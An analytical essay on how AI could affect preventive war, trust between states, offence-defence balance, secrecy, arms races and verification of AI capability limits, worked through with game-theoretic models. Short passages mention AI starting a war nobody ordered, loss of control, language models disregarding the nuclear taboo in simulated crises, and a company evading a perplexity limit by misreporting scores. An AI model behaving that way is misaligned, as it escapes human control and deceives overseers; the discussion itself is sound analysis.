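Powell gives a more general condition for a model with unlimited periods and a state that cares a great deal about the future. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, the declining state will attack when

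Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the value, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough, because the rise cannot exceed 100 points. The shift must also be fast. When war destroys a fifth, a single rise of 40 points would be enough, but four rises of 10 points would not, because at each step the declining state is still strong enough to get acceptable terms.

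In Fearon's view, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than because it expects its rival to attack. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States did not expect an Iraqi invasion. On his reading, it fought to stop Iraq from gaining so much oil that Iraq could set terms for everyone else.

German and Austrian leaders had a similar worry about Russia in 1914. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which they thought might break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger. This worry made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

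A rising state (B) can sometimes keep a rival (A) from attacking by giving away part of its new strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when one great power gained territory, the others expected it to let them make gains too, a practice known as compensation. Software is easier to share than a province, so B could in principle give A a copy of its AI system. But A would have to believe that the copy was as good as the original and contained nothing that would let B switch it off.

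### North and South with powerful AI

North and South do not quite fit this example, because B wanted the whole territory and South does not want any of North's. If North could be certain that South would always be content with the border, it would not matter how powerful South's AI became. Fearon's declining state understands its rival's motives perfectly, and it attacks only because the rival would use its new strength to take more. For two contented nations, the danger has to come from doubt about what the other wants or may want later.

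Suppose North values each period in which it keeps its territory and independence at 1, and would gain nothing from conquering South. A surprise attack would probably remove any danger from South, but it might fail and would kill many people, so North values war at 0.7 per period, or 1.33 over two periods if the second counts 0.9 as much as the first. If North waits, it gets 1 now, then 1 later if South stays peaceful or nothing if South becomes hostile. If q is the chance that South stays peaceful, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9q, which is better than attacking if q is above about 37%. Most peaceful neighbours would trust each other that much.

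Now suppose that AI lets North disable South's defences quickly and with very few deaths, so that war is worth 0.9 per period, or 1.71 in all. Waiting is now better only if q is above about 79%. North still wants to keep its own land and leave South alone, but peace requires twice as much trust as before.

If the president approves the generals' system, trust is also likely to fall. South will discover that its peaceful neighbour is building a system that can disable its defences, and may build a similar one or strike before North's is ready. North's generals will then point to South's preparations as evidence that they were right. If the technology allows it, North would do better to protect its own defences without threatening South's.

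Making AI more reliable does not necessarily remove this danger. An adviser to the president that was aligned, which AI researchers define as doing what the people responsible for it intend, would try to protect North's territory and independence. If it estimated that war was worth 1.71, and that waiting was worth 1.63 because South was only 70% likely to stay peaceful, it would recommend an attack because it was faithfully pursuing North's values.

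Alignment could also increase the risk of a preventive war by making a shift of power larger. A government will be reluctant to depend on AI that might disobey it in a war, so a reliable system could give it more power than an unreliable one. Suppose that B's unreliable system would leave A with 0.3 in the second period, while a reliable one would leave A with nothing. In the earlier example, the first case leads to peace and the second to war. But alignment reduces some other risks of war, since an aligned system might help two governments find a deal they had missed, and an unaligned one might start a war that nobody ordered.

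A preventive attack over AI would make sense only under demanding conditions. The calculation for A holds only if victory now would protect it in both periods. If bombing B's data centres merely delayed B's system for one period, A would get 0.6 now and nothing later, and would do better to accept peace on bad terms. The attack might well cause only a delay, since B's researchers would still know how to build the system and could obtain new chips.

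A would also have to be confident that the system would work before attacking. Suppose there is an even chance that it will fail and leave A able to command 0.6 in the second period. A can then expect an average of 0.3, which makes peace worth 1.27, so it does not attack. Exaggerated claims about AI may therefore be dangerous, because when a company tells investors that its next system will transform the balance of power, foreign governments hear the claim too.

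### Why friends' weapons do not frighten

Somebody who thinks values decide can reply that the result for North and South depends on trust, and that some countries trust each other almost completely. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is What States Make of it*, observed that Canada and Cuba are in similar positions relative to the United States, yet American military power means something very different to each. Wendt's conclusion is that the lack of a world government does not determine how states treat one another. It is compatible with at least three kinds of relationship:

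- In a competitive system, each state sees another's gain as its own loss.
- In an individualistic system, states look after their own security and are indifferent to that of others.
- In a cooperative system, states treat the security of each as the responsibility of all.

Structural theorists usually assume one of the first two, in which every state has to rely on itself. Wendt argues that states learn this attitude from how others treat them, and can begin to unlearn it when a rival reassures them, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s. In his later essay comparing British and North Korean nuclear weapons, he wrote that security dilemmas "are not acts of God: they are effects of practice", though he accepted that states may be unable to escape one they have created.

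Wendt's argument is a good explanation of why a British breakthrough in AI would alarm Washington less than a Chinese one. In terms of the earlier numbers, Americans would put the chance that Britain will stay friendly close to 100%, so even a very effective surprise attack with very small losses would not tempt them. But the argument only partly supports premise 4, because trust is a feature of the relationship and not of either nation's values. North and South both have peaceful values but may still distrust each other. The value amplification argument would need an account of how each nation learns the other's values.

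Structural theorists have concentrated on states' uncertainty about what other states will want in the future. Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, criticised Wendt for neglecting how this uncertainty affects states' behaviour. Past cooperation is evidence of what a government wants today, but weaker evidence of what its successors will want. Jervis noted that leaders cannot bind those who come after them, however committed they are to the present arrangement. A friendly country could elect a hostile president the year after its AI system is ready.

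A structural theorist can also explain some friendships without appealing to shared values. Britain and France welcomed each other's weapons after 1933 because both had reason to fear Germany. Canada and Cuba are harder to explain this way, since they are similarly placed and both much weaker than the United States. Wendt concedes that states meeting for the first time may be in a situation where only those that look after themselves survive, and that structural theorists may then be right to treat self-interest as fixed.

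The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Wendt's evidence comes mostly from relationships that people already know to be friendly or hostile, while the structural argument is strongest when motives are unclear or power is about to change. Decades of friendship can make q so high that no likely technology would lead to war, but when two countries trust each other only moderately, a new technology can determine whether they go to war.

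### The nuclear taboo

Nuclear weapons offer a different reason to think values restrain states. No country has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning each side fears retaliation. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) argued that this explanation is wrong or incomplete. Luck played a part, and so did a growing belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable.

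Tannenwald's later book, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, compares four times American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: against Japan in 1945, in the Korean and Vietnam Wars, and in the Gulf War of 1991. They used them only against Japan, before the taboo had developed. American restraint in the Gulf War is especially hard to explain by deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

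Structural theorists have answers to this as well. Tannenwald acknowledged that, for those who explain politics by power, a tradition of not using nuclear weapons would reflect the interests of the strongest nuclear states. The United States, for example, has the world's most powerful conventional forces and would lose much of that advantage if nuclear war became normal. Others would say that because the weapons are so destructive and almost impossible to defend against, any sensible government would want a convention against their use. On either view, leaders may speak of morality while doing what they would have done out of self-interest.

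The American public supports the taboo less than one might expect. *Atomic Aversion* reported a survey experiment in which Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons, and their answers depended largely on whether the weapons would be militarily useful. Leaders, officials and officers may feel the taboo more strongly than the public does, so the finding does not refute Tannenwald, but it makes it harder to trace the restraint to the values of the American people. AI systems may not have absorbed the taboo, since language models have often disregarded it in simulated crises.

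The nuclear taboo restricts how states fight but doesn't stop them from going to war, which is the more serious limitation for premise 4. American leaders rejected nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq but fought all three wars with conventional weapons.

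## What AI itself changes about war and agreement

North's president had a hard decision to make only because AI meant that a surprise attack on South would take few resources and probably work. If AI had instead made South's defences very hard to break, the same president with the same values would have had nothing to decide. This is the argument that AI's properties matter whatever nations value. The argument's strength depends on which properties real AI systems have and how much freedom governments have in using them.

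### Attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Van Evera (1998) argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. But in the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring attacks then takes large forces and any wars are large too. When attackers have a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper.

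Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that whether AI favours attack or defence can change as both sides invest more. They imagine a country that builds a wall along its border. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half the border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as valuable. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. France might have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

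In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment at first helps the attacker, who finds more gaps, and later helps the defender, who closes them. A made-up example with software shows how. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attacker and defender each find the same share of them, independently of each other. The attacker can use any flaw that it has found and the defender has not fixed:

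| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If the defender fixes every software flaw it finds, moderately good AI helps the attacker and extremely good AI helps the defender. If the defender fixes only half of them, better AI keeps helping the attacker. The balance therefore depends on how quickly hospitals, power companies and armed forces install updates, as well as on how good the AI is. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may also improve with scale, but missile defence probably won't.

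Some optimists believe that technology rarely shifts the balance between offense and defense, because deaths in war show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths don't measure this balance. The objection seems right, since easier conquest could lead to more wars with fewer deaths in each.

### Speed

During the Cold War, no proxy war grew into a direct war between the superpowers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think the danger was high throughout and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. It helped that leaders could talk to each other and had hours to decide.

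AI could take those hours away. Suppose that officials need an hour on average to recognise a false alarm, and are equally likely to do so in any minute. They would fail to recognise it about 2% of the time if they had four hours to decide, and about 85% of the time if they had ten minutes. A government that values caution may still give up the extra time if it expects to lose to a rival that reacts faster. AI might also help officials check alarms, but only if it speeds up the checking as much as it speeds up the weapons.

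Fast weapons don't necessarily shorten a war. Lindsay (2024) observes in *The More Dismal Science* that drones, used by both sides in Ukraine's war of attrition, have made it even more of a contest of endurance. Speed is most dangerous in the first hours of a crisis, when leaders can still decide not to fight.

### Sudden leads

A large, sudden shift in power can make a preventive war attractive when several small shifts would not, so it matters whether AI improves in jumps. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many tests grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. Progress at a single company can be even more sudden. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

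However, a lead on tests is not a military lead. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology whose military effects were broad but slow to arrive. A country six months ahead might lose its lead before its armed forces learned to use the technology. Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, because they need no new ships or factories, and Mythos Preview alarmed people partly because it was so good at them.

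How long a lead lasts also depends on where the useful technology comes from. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz expects military AI to spread quickly if it closely resembles commercial AI. If it depends on secret defence research, or on computing power that few can afford, the leaders will keep their advantage longer.

Governments may also think they have a lead when they don't. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes why the American armed forces tend to expect too much of new technologies. Programme managers exaggerate to get funding, the services compete with one another, and a "can-do" culture discourages doubt.

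### Secrecy

A government can parade its missiles without making them less useful, but if it revealed a cyberattack that relies on a flaw in its rival's software, the rival would fix the flaw.

Suppose A and B are disputing a territory worth 1, and each would suffer losses of 0.1 in a war. B thinks each side has an even chance of winning, so it will concede at most 0.6. But A has secretly found a way to shut down B's air defences, which raises its chance of winning to 80% and makes war worth 0.7 to A. If B knew this, it would concede up to 0.9 and the two could settle. But A cannot prove its advantage without revealing the flaw, and once B fixed it, the odds would be even again. A therefore gains more by attacking than by accepting B's best offer. Japan had a similar reason to hide its plans from Russia in 1904, but with software this problem could become routine. Lindsay concludes that if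 AI makes states more powerful without making that power visible, miscalculation becomes more likely.

AI can also hide how much a government cares about a dispute. A government that sends soldiers shows that it is willing to lose some of them. One that sends drones may be just as determined, or it may be unwilling to accept any losses, and its opponent cannot tell which. The opponent may then look for another way to hurt the government. Lindsay cites a study of Pakistan in which militants under drone attack tended to carry out more attacks on civilians.

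AI could raise or lower the cost of war. If fighting with machines cut each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.02, the bargaining range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.04, leaving little room for a deal. But AI can also make weapons more destructive, which would widen the range. Lindsay therefore thinks AI's overall effect on war can't be determined from the technology alone.

### Weaker states and armed groups

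If AI spreads easily, it will narrow the gap between the great powers and everyone else. It will also give more governments and armed groups the means to start a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues warn that small wars could then draw in great powers. For a single small war, their model comes to

risk = chance that great powers join opposite sides × chance that the conflict escalates × (1 − chance that they calm it down).

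With invented chances of 20%, 10% and 90%, the risk is 0.2%. If AI changed them to 30%, 20% and 80%, the risk would be 1.2%, six times as high. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the size of the real effect. They judge that AI is somewhat likely to increase the risk by this route, but only if small states and armed groups get sufficiently capable systems.

There were 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, so even a small risk from each would add up. Weapons and tactics already spread between conflicts. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. But Kempkey and colleagues say that only human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI.

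The spread of AI would make values matter differently than the value amplification argument implies. Peace between two great powers might depend less on what their own people want than on the values of a reckless ally or a militia that neither controls.

### Competition between values

All of these properties can change what a government does without changing what it wants. Allan Dafoe's 2015 account of technological determinism implies that competition can also select for what governments want. States differ in which technologies they adopt and how they organise themselves to use them, and some choices make a state richer or better at fighting. States that make those choices conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying. Eventually most surviving states have the effective technology and the institutions it requires, whether or not their people like either.

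Japan illustrates this well. Its rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded access. Within a few decades Japan had built a modern army, industry and bureaucracy, and in 1895 it defeated China, which had faced similar foreign pressure. Haym and Motin, in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, emphasise the beliefs of each country's elites in explaining why Japan succeeded and China failed. Their explanation leaves a role for values, but it is compatible with Dafoe's, because China's leaders were free to reject foreign methods but their country became weaker as a result.

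Dafoe does not think technology determines everything. His account applies best to many states over a long period, while someone studying a single ministry for a few years will find officials making real choices. Competition is also weaker when states have no strong rivals.

The selection is stronger when the technology gives a larger advantage. Suppose that cautious governments, which insist on human control of weapons and restrain their AI companies, hold 90% of the world's power, that bold governments hold the other 10%, and that no government changes its mind about these policies. If the power of the cautious governments grows by 3% a year and that of the bold ones by 5%, the bold governments' share will reach about 23% after 50 years. If AI raises the bold governments' growth to 10% a year, their share will reach about 75% in the same period.

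Premise 3 of the value amplification argument is true of every nation in this example, yet the technology has determined whose values have most of the power behind them. The premise would be false if the cautious governments became bold to keep up. But they might copy the bold governments' weapons without copying their attitudes. Bob Work was prepared to do this when he said that the United States might need autonomous weapons.

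AI can also have a more direct effect on what governments want. Lindsay notes that the chipmaker TSMC might make Taiwan more important to the United States. If so, AI has raised the value of the territory that the United States and China are most likely to fight over.

### What organisations do with AI

Critics of determinism reply that a technology's effects depend on the people who use it, as Horowitz argued with the example of the aircraft carrier. In his theory, how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on its cost and how much it disrupts the organisation that adopts it. An air force whose senior officers are fighter pilots, for example, may be slow to adopt aircraft that don't need pilots.

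In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay argued that war is an especially bad environment for AI. AI makes prediction easier, but a prediction is useful only with good data and somebody's judgement about what is worth doing. Companies can get both because they work under stable laws and shared standards. Wars are rare, so there is less data. The enemy also changes its behaviour to cause surprise, and politicians and officers disagree about their goals. Lindsay therefore expects AI to work best in more orderly military work, such as logistics and administration.

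A case from the 1980s supports Lindsay's view. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. The software would have had to distinguish warheads from decoys whose characteristics the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Programmers usually made military software reliable by repairing it in the field, as they had in Vietnam, but a missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs.

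Lindsay's sharp distinction between prediction and judgement is harder to defend now. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, note that AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle. Parnas's worry about testing still applies, because nobody can rehearse a war between two great powers that both rely on AI.

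Dafoe and his critics could both be right over different periods. The British navy could treat the aircraft carrier as an aid to battleships, but navies that used it better overtook Britain's. The critics' reply also gives little support to premise 4, that war depends on values, because budgets, promotion rules and habits of command are not values. Two countries that want the same things may use AI very differently because one has better-run armed forces.

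### Better information and binding promises

AI could also make agreements easier to reach. States sometimes fight because they misjudge what their rivals will accept. In the earlier example of a bluff, A did not know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.4, so it made a large demand that had a 50% chance of leading to war. Suppose an AI system can now predict which cost B faces and is right 90% of the time. A will make the large demand only when the system predicts a cost of 0.4, and the chance of war falls to 5%.

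But better information can also make a cautious government bolder. If war would cost A 0.25 instead of 0.1, then without AI it would have made the small demand and there would have been no war. With the same 90% accurate system, A does better by making the large demand whenever the system reports a reluctant rival, so the chance of war rises from zero to 5%. So A's values, specifically how much it minds war, determine whether the same technology makes war more or less likely. The information may also be useful for fighting, since a system that can count a rival's missiles may be able to target them.

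The other hope is that AI could solve the commitment problem. Two governments might have AI systems carry out part of an agreement, using rules both could inspect. Each could run a copy of the other's system through thousands of simulated crises to check whether it kept to the agreement. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation, transparency and monitoring that protects private information among the directions for research.

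For this to work, the system that a government shows its rival must be the one it actually uses. The government must also be unable to replace the system later, when breaking the promise has become profitable. Software alone cannot guarantee either condition, because the government controls the computers and still no court has authority over it. A joint system might help if it controlled something that neither side could seize, such as money held in a third country.

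The power to make binding commitments can also be dangerous. Hammond and colleagues warn of threats, extortion and mistaken commitments that nobody can undo. If A can bind itself to share a territory, it can also bind itself to attack unless B hands the territory over. B then has a reason to make its own binding threat first, and if both make threats at about the same time, they will fight a war that neither wanted. Hammond and colleagues therefore suggest keeping humans involved and limiting the power to commit, though a promise that a human can cancel is less binding.

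AI systems aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. Even systems with the same goal may fail to cooperate when each has information the other lacks, which was the problem between North and South.

### Perplexity limits and missile counts

States can make an agreement about AI itself only if each can check whether the others are keeping it. A dispute between two American companies in late 2026 shows how hard this is. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that they have enough safeguards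 before passing each one.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually came next. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing at random between four words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum, and no company could go below it until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

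Perplexity is attractive partly because it reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. Somebody at the evaluation organisation METR called it much better than computing power alone for this reason, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

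They wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind, which is an example of Dafoe's selection mechanism among companies. OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published the company's figures in December and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. He pointed out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A company might also get round the limit by leaving some material out of pre-training, reporting a worse score, and teaching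 the model that material afterwards.

Missile treaties had a similar problem. The first American-Soviet agreement to limit offensive nuclear weapons, in 1972, restricted missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries added warheads. A limit on perplexity could likewise lead countries to compete on whatever it didn't measure.

Yet missile launchers were much easier to check than AI models are. A silo is large and takes months to build, and satellite photographs of it don't reveal how the missile works. An AI model is a file that somebody can copy and hide, and an inspector needs access to it to measure its perplexity. The measurement is also valuable to rivals, as Pachocki acknowledged when he said that publishing OpenAI's figures gave its competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Data centres are easier to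 see, but counting them doesn't capture improvements in training methods.

Companies can choose to give inspectors more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of its own risk teams. The United States and China seem unlikely to give each other's inspectors that much access today. But American and Soviet inspectors eventually visited each other's missile bases, which would have seemed just as unlikely in the 1950s.

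How much checking an agreement needs depends on values as well as technology. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 units to a country, and undetected cheating by the other side would do it 100 units of damage. If a friendly country is 5% likely to cheat, the expected damage is only 5 units, so the agreement is worth signing without inspections. If a hostile country is 50% likely to cheat, inspectors must catch at least 80% of the cheating to make the agreement worthwhile. If more powerful AI makes undetected cheating three times as damaging, inspectors must catch at least a third of the friendly country's cheating and about 93% of the hostile country's. They are unlikely to manage that with a perplexity score alone.

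## Arms races: how hostility and a technological lead combine

An arms race is a competition in which states add to or improve their weapons mainly because their rivals are doing the same. If two governments cannot check what each other is building, each may decide that it should build faster.

Companies also race for customers, staff and chips, but a company that comes second loses only business, while a state may lose territory or its independence to a rival. States therefore care how strong they are compared with their rivals. The two kinds of race can overlap, because a company may sell the same model to an insurer and an air force. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that states, firms and researchers are running several AI races at once, each with its own incentives.

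*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes races to stockpile an existing weapon from races to develop a new one. Stockpiling missiles wastes money and may lead to war. Developing a new weapon adds the risk of an accident, because the fastest way to build it may not be the safest. An accident at a Soviet biological weapons laboratory released anthrax that killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk.

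The evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed. In early statistical studies, rapid build-ups and wars went together. Susan Sample found in 1997 that most arms races came with a higher chance of conflict, but nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals did not. Even where arms races and war go together, hostility might cause both.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Abraham and colleagues model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose whether to develop it carefully or to race, and one of them is certain to get it first. The winner receives W and the loser L. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. A careful country facing one that races wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country races, both countries'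 payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

Suppose that W is 10, L is 2, c is 1 and x is 20%. The first number in each cell is A's average payoff and the second is B's:

| Hostile pair (L = 2) | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| A races | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

If B is careful, A gets 7.4 by racing and 6 by being careful. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 2.6 by being careful. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. Its name comes from a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other, though they would do better if both stayed silent.

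Now suppose that the countries are on better terms, so each thinks the other's victory is worth 8 instead of 2:

| Friendlier pair (L = 8) | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 9, 9 | 7.4, 8.6 |
| A races | 8.6, 7.4 | 8, 8 |

A now does best by copying B. If both are careful, neither gains by switching, but if B races, A should race too. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts. The technology is the same in both tables, and the game changed only because each country minds losing less.

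The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c,

and otherwise a stag hunt. The left side is 2.4 for the hostile pair and 0.6 for the friendlier one. Changing the technology can have the same effect as changing the values. If racing gave so little extra speed that x was 40%, the hostile pair's figure would fall to 0.8 and they would be in a stag hunt as well. They would also be in one if the cost of racing rose to 4.

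*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a gloomier result. It assumes that each state values its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That multiple, the "rivalry coefficient", measures hostility. Because the formula has no term for disaster, a state that follows it will always race.

Countries in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they play repeatedly, because each can punish the other later for racing now. But once AGI arrives, there may be no later round. Abraham and colleagues therefore include a chance that AGI arrives in each round. If, until AGI arrives, the hostile pair earn 0.2 more per round from careful development than from racing, then careful development is stable only when AGI is less than 12.5% likely to arrive in any one round. Restraint may therefore break down as AGI gets closer.

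Babic and Wong (2026) apply the stag hunt to the United States and China in a Fortune opinion article, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They argue that two sides in a race compete for something only one can have, but one country's use of an AI model does not use it up, and anybody can download the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The "stag" is partly the commercial gain from developing AI together and partly the prevention of shared mistakes, such as an escalation that begins because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

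Babic and Wong's description suits AI as a product better than AI as a weapon, because two countries can both have good medical software but cannot both have a military advantage over each other. The countries are in a stag hunt only if both governments would rather be careful together than race ahead alone. Babic and Wong give good reasons why governments should prefer this, but no evidence that governments do.

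### Slowing down and stopping

The sums change if restraint means building nothing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, considers two countries that could build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing happens and both get 0. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and losing control of the system is worth −9 to everyone. If q is the chance of losing control, a country that builds while its rival holds back gets

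(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q,

which is less than 0 when q is above 10%. Above that level, neither country would want to break an agreement that the other was keeping. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1% risk is enough, and if the two are equal in size the risk must exceed 50%.

This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. In Abraham and colleagues' model, how bad losing would be does matter, because one country wins even when both are careful. Bitter enemies might therefore find it easier to agree to stop than to race more slowly.

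Hostility still affects how much a country must trust its rival before it halts. With a 20% risk of losing control, a country in the example should halt if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing the race were worth −5 instead of −1, it would need to be 71% sure.

Hunter Ash, a critic quoted in the essay, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them unused as a threat, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action. A country that held back from building one would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival cheated and succeeded. This is a good reason to demand a lot of trust before stopping, but it doesn't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

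### Racing to the Precipice

These games treat care as a yes-or-no choice and mostly assume that the countries are level. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose how careful to be and give one of them a lead. Their rules are short:

- Each team has a capability, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
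- The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

The letter e stands for enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

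A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so the two have the same units. With a capability lead of 0.3, the leader can be 30 percentage points safer than its rival and still tie. How many months that lead represents depends on how much time each precaution takes.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on what would tempt the second team to overtake. Suppose that the leader chooses safety s. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − lead. It would then succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth s − lead. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader succeeds, which is worth s(1 − e). It will stay behind as long as

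s(1 − e) ≥ s − lead,

which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses

s = the smaller of 1 and lead/e.

With a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 0.3 allows complete safety. An enmity of 1 cuts the leader's safety to 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. Other combinations work in the same way:

| Lead | Safety if e = 0.1 | Safety if e = 0.3 | Safety if e = 0.6 | Safety if e = 1 |
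|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

In this model, safety depends on the ratio of the technological lead to enmity. While safety is incomplete, halving enmity does as much good as doubling the lead. The effect of a change in values therefore depends on the size of the lead. When the lead is 0.3, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.3 removes the danger completely, and reducing it further makes no difference to safety.

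When neither team has a lead, the model predicts that any enmity between them removes all safety. If both took the same precautions, either could guarantee a win by taking slightly fewer. The other would then cut its own a little further, and so on until none were left. Only teams with no enmity would avoid this. The model therefore implies that Britain and the United States would abandon every precaution if they were exactly level and each slightly preferred to win. This result is implausible, and it follows from the assumption that the smallest advantage guarantees victory.

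Disaster in this model means an AI that goes wrong, so two hostile countries might avoid war for the whole race and still suffer a disaster at the end of it.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill counts for more and risk-taking for less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

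| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Openness is more dangerous than secrecy when the teams are bitter enemies and the maximum capability is high, but less dangerous when enmity is milder and the maximum is low. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row becomes 67%.

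Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, the chance that the higher-scoring side wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × gap in scores)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If m is 0 the race is pure luck, and as m grows the results approach those of *Racing to the Precipice*. Races generally become more dangerous as m rises, because cutting corners is more likely to pay. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness was riskier than secrecy only when m was above about 6, where a gap of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. Below that, openness was safer, since a weak team that can see how far behind it is has little reason to gamble.

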